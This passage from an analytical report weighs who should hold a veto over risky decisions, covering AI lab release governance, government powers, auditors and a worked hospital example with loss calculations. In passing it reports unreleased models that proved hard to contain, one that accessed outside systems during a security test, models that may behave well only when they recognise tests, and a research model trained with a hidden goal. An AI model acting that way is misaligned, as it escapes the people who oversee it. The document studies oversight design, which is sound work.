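| Who recommends | The same experts, in a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Unclear |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Top leadership | Launch Review forum |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board, through its authority over the chief executive | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Presumably senior management and Alphabet's board |
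| Who appoints and removes the people who decide | The board for the chief executive; the policy sets no rule for the officer | The board for the chief executive | Presumably Google's management |
| Who chooses the board | The Trust elects a majority of directors | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can also remove directors | Alphabet's shareholders, with most votes in the hands of two founders |

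Parts of the OpenAI column may already be out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its framework. In the same week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether models could help people build biological weapons or break into networks. Senior staff in other groups took over the work. The same experts may still assess the same dangers, but without a team whose head can object for all of them. The engineers who studied Columbia's wing had a similar problem, because they had no defined place under the mission's managers.

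The Responsible Scaling Officer is the only person in the table whose job is to apply a safety policy and whose approval is required for a release. The policy has no procedure for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule protecting the officer from dismissal. Bob Lund at Thiokol was also a senior expert whose agreement mattered, and he changed his mind when his superior pressed him.

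### Electing directors and stopping a release

The main power of Anthropic's Trust, which people sometimes describe as a check on dangerous releases, is to elect directors. The seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public.

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a model that the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust think is dangerous. Unless the approval rests on marginal risk, the trustees have to persuade the board to overrule the chief executive, or replace some directors so that the new board does. By then, millions of people may have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic could still withdraw it from its own servers, but could not undo what people had done with it.

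The trustees' narrow veto over Risk Reports works much faster than their power over directors, and only the veto could stop a release in time. However, the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy that grants the veto. The trustees' power over directors gives them some protection, because they can threaten to replace a board that takes the veto away.

A board with a clear right to dismiss its chief executive may still be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The dispute was not about a particular release, but a board that wants to block a valuable model could face the same resistance from staff and investors.

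In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Trust the right to order an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the board first saw the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may require this later. For now, a reviewer could find a serious error after the model has been released.

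### Employees who doubt that models are safe

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the best recent evidence that, inside the companies, assessing a model's safety is separate from having authority over its release. It is an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be safely released. Sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

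OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The report shows that many employees disagree with what they expect their executives to do. It does not describe a case in which assessors recommended against a release and an executive released the model anyway. The sources are anonymous, people with strong worries are more likely to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a twentieth of the staff or half of it. We also do not know how many of them had tested the models. A billing engineer frightened only by a colleague's account, for example, is not a judge in the sense used here.

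A week later, on 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei announced the pause in an essay, so at least one executive was willing to hold models back. The pause could still confirm the employees' complaint about authority, because Anthropic, which started it, can also end it. Staff who thought it ended too early could report a breach of the policy, anonymously if they wished, but the policy gives them no right to prolong the pause.

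Anthropic's point about internal models also matters for the design of any veto. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents. A veto on release would have prevented none of these, because the harm came earlier. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a security test. Whoever is supposed to stop dangerous models therefore needs authority over training and internal use as well as release. Anthropic's policy gives its officer a say in development decisions, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" threshold.

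Even the best-informed people may be unable to judge a model well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, an honest expert with a veto will approve it.

### Government testing institutes

Neither the British nor the American testing institute can block a release. The UK government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and said it would not be a regulator. The institute depends on companies to share their models, and can warn the company and ministers if it finds a danger. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models under voluntary agreements.

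The Executive Office of the President's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, provided for classified tests of AI models. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Formally, the government could therefore judge a model but not block its release. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but criticised the administration for dismantling earlier safeguards in its first year and discovering only later that it needed them (O'Brien, 2026).

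On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreign countries and people, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Such a request carries more weight when the government has just shown that it can take a competitor's best products off the market. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

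The withdrawal resembles the refusal exercise in the audit, and the department passed this test because the models did become unavailable. It is much less clear who judged them. The Center and the bureau that runs export controls are both part of the Commerce Department, so expert testers could easily have advised the officials who acted. It is not known whether they did, what they tested or what changed by 1 July. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government stopped two dangerous models or imposed a false block that prevented 19 days of useful work.

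### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had a formal power to restrict models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web reported when these powers took effect that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are separate from the Act's postponed duties on people who oversee high-risk systems.

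Under the Act, a provider can release a model without the Commission's approval. The provider assesses the risks itself and documents how it manages them, and the Commission may intervene after release. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI describes how it assesses and reduces serious risks, to meet the EU's code of practice and a Californian law. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission's powers cover models that a company uses only internally.

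The Commission can draw on technical staff in its AI Office and on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate it. Among government bodies, this is the clearest attempt to connect people who can judge a model with a body that can block it. But an alert doesn't block a model by itself. Officials have to open an evaluation, find a problem and order a remedy, normally after talking to the company. If that took three months, the company might release a newer model before the order arrived.

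Access has been another obstacle. PPC Land reported in June that the EU had to ask the US administration for permission to access Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to a comparable cyber model in May. Since August the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation, but a fine may not help much if the provider's own government forbids it to share the model.

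### Safety teams and auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to add judges of their own. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary, though an Indian news report, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), describes them as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves.

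The companies agreed on dates in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company should do | Does it include a power to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No |
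| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if a company writes one into its standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Only if the board gives the committee one |

The controls should, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, the kind of incident that OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with in 2026. But the December commitments attach no consequence to an adverse finding, so a company could release a model its auditor had found unsafe without breaking any of the published terms. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline, so a company could release a model before its audit was finished.

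The board committee is the most likely way for an auditor's finding to affect a release decision. If the auditor reports directly to the committee and the committee can delay a release, the accord could give all six companies something like OpenAI's existing arrangement. However, the committee's stated task is to review whether the company complies with the accord, and a company can comply by hiring an auditor and still ignore the auditor's warnings.

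### The dispute over giving evaluators a veto

Anthropic argues in its policy that the industry would be safest if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments are adequate. The company says it can't commit to this alone, and it proposes such bodies for all the leading developers together. Amodei also wants a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles for one. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. They can see much more than an ordinary auditor, but this access doesn't give them the right to block a release.

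Supporters of a veto for evaluators can point to the companies' incentives. Executives gain from a release while the public bears much of the risk, and in that situation Fama and Jensen would have different people propose and approve the decision. An evaluator with a veto could also act at once, whereas a regulator might need months to open a case. It could also insist on enough time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, while one person who tested GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient. An evaluator who disagreed could use a veto to delay the release, whereas one who only advises has to finish by the launch date or publish too late.

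Opponents of giving private evaluators a veto ask who would be accountable for a mistaken refusal. Shareholders can replace directors, and a company can challenge the Commission in court. But a private evaluator might face no consequence for blocking a useful medical model, so concern for its reputation would tend to make it refuse too much. A right of appeal would help, but whoever heard the appeals would also need expertise and would hold the final veto.

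A veto may also corrupt the assessment. When a bad finding can cost a company billions, the company has a strong reason to choose a lenient evaluator or put pressure on a strict one. Suppose an evaluator recognises 80% of dangerous models. If it can only advise, it softens 10% of its adverse findings and the company acts on 60% of the rest, which stops 43% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6). If it has a veto, it doesn't need the company's agreement, but it may soften more findings because the pressure on it is greater. The veto still stops more dangerous models as long as the evaluator softens fewer than 46% of its adverse findings.

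Evaluators who depend on the companies they check can give very inaccurate reports. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check some readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less.

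Measuring smoke is simpler than judging an AI model, and easier to re-check. The problem is probably worse for AI, because a softened judgement about a model is harder to expose than a false reading. The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as the Gujarati plants did. Anthropic's policy partly matches the researchers' remedy, since the Trust must approve outside reviewers and they may not have a financial interest in the company. The policy also rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies.

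Conflict-of-interest rules shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators. Many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for the companies that build them, or used to and may still own shares. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this kind of review has no well-established organizations or procedures. More funding could increase the number of trained evaluators over several years, but models change faster than that.

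What looks like a lack of expertise may partly be a lack of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data identified the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would, failed. Four teams and one model are too few to establish a detection rate, but this is the closest thing to a planted case at the level of a whole model. It suggests that an outside evaluator with a veto but only a customer's access could end up like the hospital's IT change manager, able to refuse a model but unable to judge whether to.

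## Deciding who should hold the veto

An organization that has tested its overseers can estimate the expected loss from each way of assigning the veto and choose the smallest. In the hospital, a share p of the agent's proposals is harmful, a missed harm costs H, and a false block costs c. If the pharmacist holds the veto, the expected loss per proposal is

p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fc.

The first term covers the harmful changes she misses and the second covers the harmless ones she stops. If she only advises and the manager acts solely on her flags, the expected loss is

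p(1 − sqa)H + (1 − p)fqbc,

where q is the chance that a flag reaches him in time, and a and b are the shares of true and false flags he acts on.

The numbers below are invented. One change in a hundred is harmful (p = 0.01), and the loss from a false block is 10. The pharmacist has s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, and her flags have q = 0.9, a = 0.7 and b = 0.2. When the manager relies on his own judgement, his rates are 0.30 and 0.025. H is 1,000 for an opioid limit and 20 for a limit on a mild antacid.

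| Who can block | Loss at H = 1,000 | Loss at H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| Manager alone | 7.25 | 0.39 |
| Manager, on the pharmacist's advice | 5.05 | 0.19 |
| Pharmacist alone | 2.50 | 0.54 |
| Either of them | 2.13 | 0.76 |
| Only both together | 7.61 | 0.16 |

Giving the pharmacist the veto halves the loss for opioids compared with taking her advice, but for antacids it is worse than no oversight. In 10,000 antacid changes, she stops 80 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, so at H = 20 she prevents losses of 1,600 and causes losses of 4,950.

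She should hold the veto, instead of advising, once H exceeds about 137. Across all values of H, the cheapest arrangement changes four times.

| Cost of a missed harm | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | No oversight |
| 5 to 29 | Both must agree to block |
| 29 to 137 | Pharmacist advises |
| 137 to 392 | Pharmacist alone |
| Above 392 | Either may block |

These boundaries are imprecise. The boundary of 137 could be anywhere from 73 to 338, given the intervals from the planted-case test for the pharmacist's two rates. She should still have the veto over opioid limits, but at H = 200 the hospital can't tell whether she should have it. The boundary also depends on how often the manager acts on her true flags. If he acted on 95% of them, it would rise to about 350, so a hospital that repairs its escalation path has less reason to move the veto.

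### When two people share a veto

The last two rows of the loss table follow a pattern that *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) derives for organizations that choose projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. If each reviewer approves a project with probability x, the hierarchy accepts it with probability x² and the polyarchy with probability x(2 − x), which is larger. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The hospital is a hierarchy if either person can block a change, because the change then needs both approvals, and a polyarchy if both must agree to block it.

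*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that Felipe Csaszar tested these predictions on mutual funds in 2012. He found that funds requiring more agreement before buying a stock made fewer bad purchases but missed more good ones.

A hierarchy and a polyarchy treat a change differently only when the reviewers disagree. In 10,000 changes, the pharmacist and the manager would disagree about 62 harmful ones and 718 harmless ones. Blocking all of these, as a hierarchy does, prevents more loss than it causes if H is above about 116. A hierarchy is therefore better for opioids, but a polyarchy is better for antacids.

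Sah and Stiglitz assume that all reviewers are equally good, but the hospital's are not, so it matters who objects. When only the pharmacist objects, blocking is worthwhile if H is above 86. When only the manager objects, H has to be above 392.

Reviewers may also become more lenient when someone else is checking. Sah and Stiglitz find that reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower bar for approval because another person will look at whatever they pass. At H = 1,000, adding the manager's veto reduces the loss from 2.50 to 2.13. But if the veto made the pharmacist less careful and her detection rate fell below 0.75, with no change in her false alarms, the hospital would do better with her as the only reviewer.

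### Errors that people share

The loss table assumes that the pharmacist and the manager make independent errors. The results change a good deal if their errors overlap, as these losses at H = 1,000 show.

| How their flags overlap | Either may block | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.13 | 7.61 |
| She flags everything he flags | 2.50 | 7.25 |
| She catches every harmful change he catches, but their false alarms are independent | 2.73 | 7.01 |
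| He catches every harmful change she misses, and their false alarms are independent | 0.73 | 9.01 |

In the second row, the manager adds nothing, so sharing the veto has the same effect as giving it to one of them. In the third row, he adds only false blocks.

Human reviewers and automatic checks often seem to miss the same problems. In Anthropic's experiment with coding prompts, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands. The human testers refused six of those, but would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the software's.

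AI reviewers share errors too. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer barely reduced the loss, because its answers were nearly identical. Models from different families also had substantially correlated errors. A hospital that checks its agent with a second copy of the same model should expect little benefit from the second copy.

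Li and Hai also compared ways of setting the number of approvals a proposal needs. Accounting for the severity of the two errors reduced the loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50, and adding the measured overlap reduced it only a little more, to 50.77. These results come from benchmark tasks, but they suggest that the hospital should estimate H and c before it spends much effort on correlations.

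### Holds that someone else can lift

Where a harm would be severe and hard to reverse, the judge should at least be able to impose a temporary hold. Suppose the pharmacist's holds always take effect in time. A second pharmacist reviews them and lifts 80% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, and the delay from each lifted false hold adds a loss of 1. The expected loss is 2.54 at H = 1,000, nearly as low as with a full veto, and 0.19 at H = 20, the same as with advice. A hold is therefore a good choice for an organization that is unsure how large H is.

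This principle fails when leaving things as they are is the dangerous option. If the pumps already have a wrong limit and the agent proposes to correct it, a hold keeps the wrong limit in use.

Someone other than the judge should be able to lift the hold, and should give reasons for doing so. US rules for offshore oil and gas work this way, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. After someone uses their stop-work authority, work resumes only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides the danger has passed, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

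By contrast, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stops a drug trial, the same division director can impose and lift the hold, according to the agency's manual (FDA (2018)). This keeps both decisions with someone who understands the science. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* describes this *clinical hold* as an order that delays or suspends a study. The agency must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to review the answer. A company that disagrees can use a separate dispute procedure.

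Some commenters on the drug rules wanted most holds on studies to wait until the company had used up its appeals. FDA replied in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* that its reviewers have little time, since a study may begin 30 days after the company gives notice. An AI agent leaves reviewers far less time, so a hold on its actions also has to take effect before any appeal.

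Separate lifting helps little when the person who lifts the holds can't judge them. Suppose the hospital's IT change manager decides whether to lift the pharmacist's holds, and lifts 30% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. The loss at H = 1,000 is then 4.54, only a little lower than the 5.05 from advice. A hospital with one pharmacist might do better to copy the FDA and let her lift her own holds, with an outside pharmacist to hear disputes.

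### When to separate the roles

Separating judge and veto holder makes sense where false blocks do a lot of harm and the second person can tell the judge's true flags from her false ones. The manager can do this to some extent, since he acts on 70% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones. If he acted on half of each, the loss from advice at H = 20 would be 0.35 instead of 0.19, and the hospital would do better with no oversight of antacid limits. Separating the roles also fails if he learns about each flag only from the pharmacist's own summary, because he then has little information to correct her with.

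An organization can save the second person's time by consulting them only about disagreements. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they differ. On six datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake videos, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and cost 28% to 44% less. It works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

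Suppose the hospital pairs its pharmacist with an automatic checker as good as she is, and a second, equally good pharmacist decides when they disagree. If their errors were independent, this arrangement would stop 90% of harmful changes and under 1% of harmless ones, for a loss of 1.11 at H = 1,000. The second pharmacist would see only about a tenth of the changes. Overlapping errors would reduce the gain, but the gain is large enough that the hospital should try the arrangement on planted cases.

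### Who should not hold a veto alone

Nobody should have a sole veto until the organization has tested their judgement. A veto holder is better than no oversight only if s/f is greater than (1 − p)c/(pH). In the example, this threshold is about 1 for opioids (H = 1,000) and about 50 for antacids (H = 20). The pharmacist's ratio is 16 and the manager's is 12, so either is worth having for opioids, but neither is for antacids. Someone who refuses a tenth of changes at random has a ratio of 1, so the hospital would believe it was protected while its loss on opioids stayed almost the same as without oversight.

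An organization can't test people on some decisions, because the harm is new or there are too few cases. It then has to give the veto to somebody untested or go without one. It can limit the damage by giving that person a hold that expires, and by testing them on the parts of the decision it can reproduce.

The veto also should not go to anyone who gains from the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this and calls it *role separation*. At the hospital, this rules out a ward manager who wants fewer alerts, even if she knows the drugs well.

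It is hard to find a disinterested judge when the only people who understand an action also gain from it, as with engineers who hold shares in the AI company whose models they test. Such people can still have the right to block. If an engineer stops a release that would make her richer, her refusal deserves attention because it goes against her own interest. Her approval deserves less, so someone else should have to approve the release as well.

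### Judges who block too much

A pharmacist with a veto doesn't suffer the harm caused by blocking useful changes, and she may also refuse too much because she is worried about her reputation. Critics of drug regulation make the same objection. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from a free-market advocacy group, argues that the people who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard".

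Regulators have an incentive to be too strict, but they do not always err that way. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, calculates what limit on the risk of approving an ineffective drug would minimise the total expected harm to patients. The usual limit is 2.5%. The paper found that the best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no effective treatment, but below 2.5% for less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer. A single standard can therefore be too strict for some cases and too lax for others, which is also a reason for the hospital not to hold antacids to the standard it uses for opioids.

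The amount of over-blocking the hospital should tolerate depends on H. At H = 1,000, the hospital does better giving the pharmacist a veto than using her only as an adviser, unless she blocks more than 36% of harmless changes. At H = 200, the limit is about 7%, close to her present rate of 5%.

The medical director and patients' representatives, not the pharmacist, should set the ratio of H to c in advance, because setting it is a value judgment.

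### Too many vetoes

After each accident, an organization is tempted to give one more department a veto. Heller, in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, describes how too many vetoes can keep property from being used, because each owner can block the others. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, makes a similar point about companies that let the technical, marketing and financial groups each reject a new idea. These companies are most likely to reject unfamiliar ideas, because people find them hard to assess and to explain to each other.

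Adding another veto is worthwhile only if the extra harmful changes it stops matter more than the extra harmless ones. Suppose the pharmacist and the manager can each block a change, and the hospital adds a finance officer who refuses a tenth of changes at random. At H = 1,000, the loss rises from 2.13 to 2.91. After a year, the hospital could point to a few dangerous changes that only the officer stopped, even though adding the officer left it worse off.

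Voting is one way to include more people without giving each of them a veto. Suppose five reviewers make independent errors, and each flags 80% of harmful changes and 20% of harmless ones. If any one of them can block a change, they stop two thirds of all harmless changes, and the loss at H = 1,000 is 6.66. If blocking takes three of the five, they stop 94% of harmful changes and 6% of harmless ones, and the loss falls to 1.15. This fits Sah's result that majority rule is best when approving everything would roughly break even and members are equally prone to both kinds of error. But five people would have to read every change, and they would probably make many of the same errors.

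An easier remedy is to limit each veto to one subject. The pharmacist could block changes to doses and the manager could block changes to the pump software, so most changes would face only one veto.

Sharing a decision also makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else. The offshore rules address this by requiring that everyone on a facility know at all times who has ultimate work authority, including when several facilities work together. The hospital could record who approved each change, who placed any hold and who lifted it, so that each person answers for their own step. But it shouldn't judge the person who lifts holds only by accidents, or that person will stop lifting them.

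### More actions than people can review

No choice of who holds the veto will help if an agent takes actions faster than people can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this *oversight saturation* and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before an accident exposes it.

Reviewers get less careful as they approve more work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Of those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% approved more, and their comments suggest they also looked less closely. Approval prompts may also be of little use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80, the user had turned approval off, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

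People may therefore catch more harmful actions if they are sent fewer to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then tires. With 125 difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw everything, and 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. Turan assumed the rate of tiring instead of measuring it in people, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind dozens of harmless ones that need approval.

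Companies have begun to sort actions by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. DORA similarly considers it a common mistake to treat all software changes equally.

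Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 10,000 changes a day, 100 of them harmful, and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours. An automatic filter that flags 90% of harmful changes and 2% of harmless ones would send 288 changes to two pharmacists, who could review them in a shift. If the pharmacists' errors are independent of the filter's, they would stop 72 of the 100 harmful changes and about 10 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

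The filter alone would then hold the veto over the other 9,712 changes, so the same principles apply to it as to a person. The hospital should test it with planted cases, build it on a different model from the agent's, and ensure that the agent's developer isn't the only one who can adjust it. For the worst actions, the hospital can leave the filter no discretion. Anthropic's auto mode has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, which its classifier is designed never to approve. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or do it themselves.

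### One action, one user and one release

A tenfold increase in the opioid limit could do severe and irreversible harm, and the pharmacist has passed a test of her judgement. The hospital should therefore let her place a hold that a second pharmacist can lift with a written reason, and let the manager block only on software grounds. Changes to antacid limits could go through after an automatic check, and she could review a sample of them later. If tests showed that the second pharmacist lifted many justified holds, the hospital should give her the full veto.

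When a ChatGPT user describes gun violence, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, the company must decide whether to suspend the account and whether to report the user to the police. A suspension is easy to reverse, so one trained reviewer should be able to impose it at once, and a colleague should be able to lift it. A police report is harder to take back, and in the earlier example a reviewer acting alone would send about 250 false reports for each real one. Requiring two such reviewers with independent errors to agree would cut that to about six, but they would catch 64% of attackers instead of 80%.

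But both reviewers read the same conversation. If the second agrees with 90% of the true flags and half of the false ones, there are still about 139 false reports for each real one. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a specialist in assessing threats, would help the company more. That person should have to answer within hours, and the first reviewer should be free to report if no answer comes, because a missed attack could kill many people. The company could test both reviewers on old cases mixed with fiction that sounds threatening. Nobody responsible for the company's revenue or publicity should be able to overrule them.

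A company can't test its safety staff on hundreds of planted models, so it is hard to justify giving them a permanent sole veto over a new model. A hold of perhaps 30 days is easier to justify. If one hold in ten turned out to be right, the holds would be worthwhile as long as that one prevented more than nine times the harm caused by a needless delay. The head of the safety staff should be able to place the hold, and it should cover internal use as well as release, since unreleased models have caused serious incidents.

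The chief executive gains from the release and so should not decide whether to lift the hold. A committee of independent directors could decide instead, after hearing directly from the safety staff, and give written reasons. The committee would need its own expertise or access to outside evaluators who have examined the model. Without either, its members would be in the same position as the IT change manager, and the company should keep the hold in place until someone qualified has examined the model.
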